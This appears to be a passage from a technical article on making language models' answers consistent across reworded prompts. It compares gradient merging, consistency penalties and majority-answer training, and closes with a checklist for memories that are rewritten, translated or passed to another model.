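Sadrieh's own method, gradient merging, has no penalty. It calculates separately how each wording would change every parameter. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions, and ordinary averaging shrank the update by about a fifth. The method first sets the smallest fifth of each wording's changes to zero. Then, for each parameter, it picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is +0.33 and the merged change is +2.5.

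The first number in each cell below is the average score, out of 100, for overlap with the correct answer. The number in brackets is the variance of a question's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) across wordings, which is lower when the model is less sensitive to wording. The variance covers only questions the model could answer with at least one wording. The first column averages three runs, each with a different single wording.

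| Model | One wording | Mixed wordings | Consistency penalty | Gradient merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 48.2 (0.128) | 52.2 (0.114) | 52.1 (0.124) | 50.0 (0.067) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 (0.136) | 54.8 (0.124) | 51.1 (0.143) | 54.1 (0.056) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 63.4 (0.036) | 65.8 (0.031) | 65.5 (0.022) | 64.3 (0.026) |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 (0.032) | 59.9 (0.033) | 56.9 (0.036) | 55.0 (0.034) |

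Mixing wordings raised every model's average score by 2 to 6 points, but made answers only slightly steadier at best. It also took about five times as many training steps as using one wording. Gradient merging roughly halved the variance in the two small models. Their average scores were no lower than with ordinary tuning, but were 2.2 and 0.7 points lower than with mixing.

On the larger models, gradient merging had no such advantage. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Only the larger models were trained with LoRA, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of model size. A method also scores better on the variance measure if it makes a model consistently wrong, because a question that goes from sometimes right to always wrong drops out of the calculation.

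The consistency penalty gave the steadiest answers on Llama3.1-8B but the least steady on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it made output probabilities agree across wordings for the training tasks but not for new ones.

Training also needs the cross-entropy loss alongside the consistency penalty. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained only for consistency learned to answer "Yes" to every question about medical images, so its answers were perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance.

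When correct answers aren't available, a model can be trained on its own majority answer instead. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question in 4 to 15 wordings, took any answer that more than half of the wordings produced, and trained the model to give that answer for all of them. A second term in the loss moved the model's predictions for wordings where it was unsure or disagreed with the majority toward its predictions for wordings where it was confident. On 11 datasets, the agreement of Qwen2.5-3B's answers across wordings rose by 11.6 points and its average F1, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9. Most of the F1 gain came from training on the majority answer, since training without the second term raised F1 by 8.4 points. Models trained on only some of the wordings also improved on the others.

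Like the vote, the method works poorly when the majority is wrong. On WiC, a test of word meanings where this was often the case, agreement rose by 2 points but F1 fell by 1.5.

*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) instead trains models against the worst case, by searching for small shifts in the hidden states that act like a damaging paraphrase. This raised the win rate with the worst paraphrases by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

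These experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and none of them tested reworded versions of a supplied memory. A team that is already fine-tuning a model can add varied wordings to its data with little extra effort. Training a model solely to improve how it handles reworded memories would be risky.

### A checklist for a memory that will change hands

For a memory that a model will rewrite, a translator will translate or a different model will receive:

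- Keep the original text and its date, and make every new version from the original instead of from the previous version.
- List the memory's instructions, conditions, names and numbers, and check each one in the new version. Leave commands, file paths and answer labels untranslated.
- Save alternative phrasings as search terms for the same record, in every language that queries will use.
- Measure the new model without the memory first. It may already solve the tasks, or gain nothing from the original wording.
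- Test the original and several rewordings by inserting them directly, and then test the search. Include a mismatched memory.
- Decide in advance how much loss is acceptable, and make the final check on unused tasks with unused rewordings.
- Repeat the check when the model, the tools or the instructions for consolidation change.
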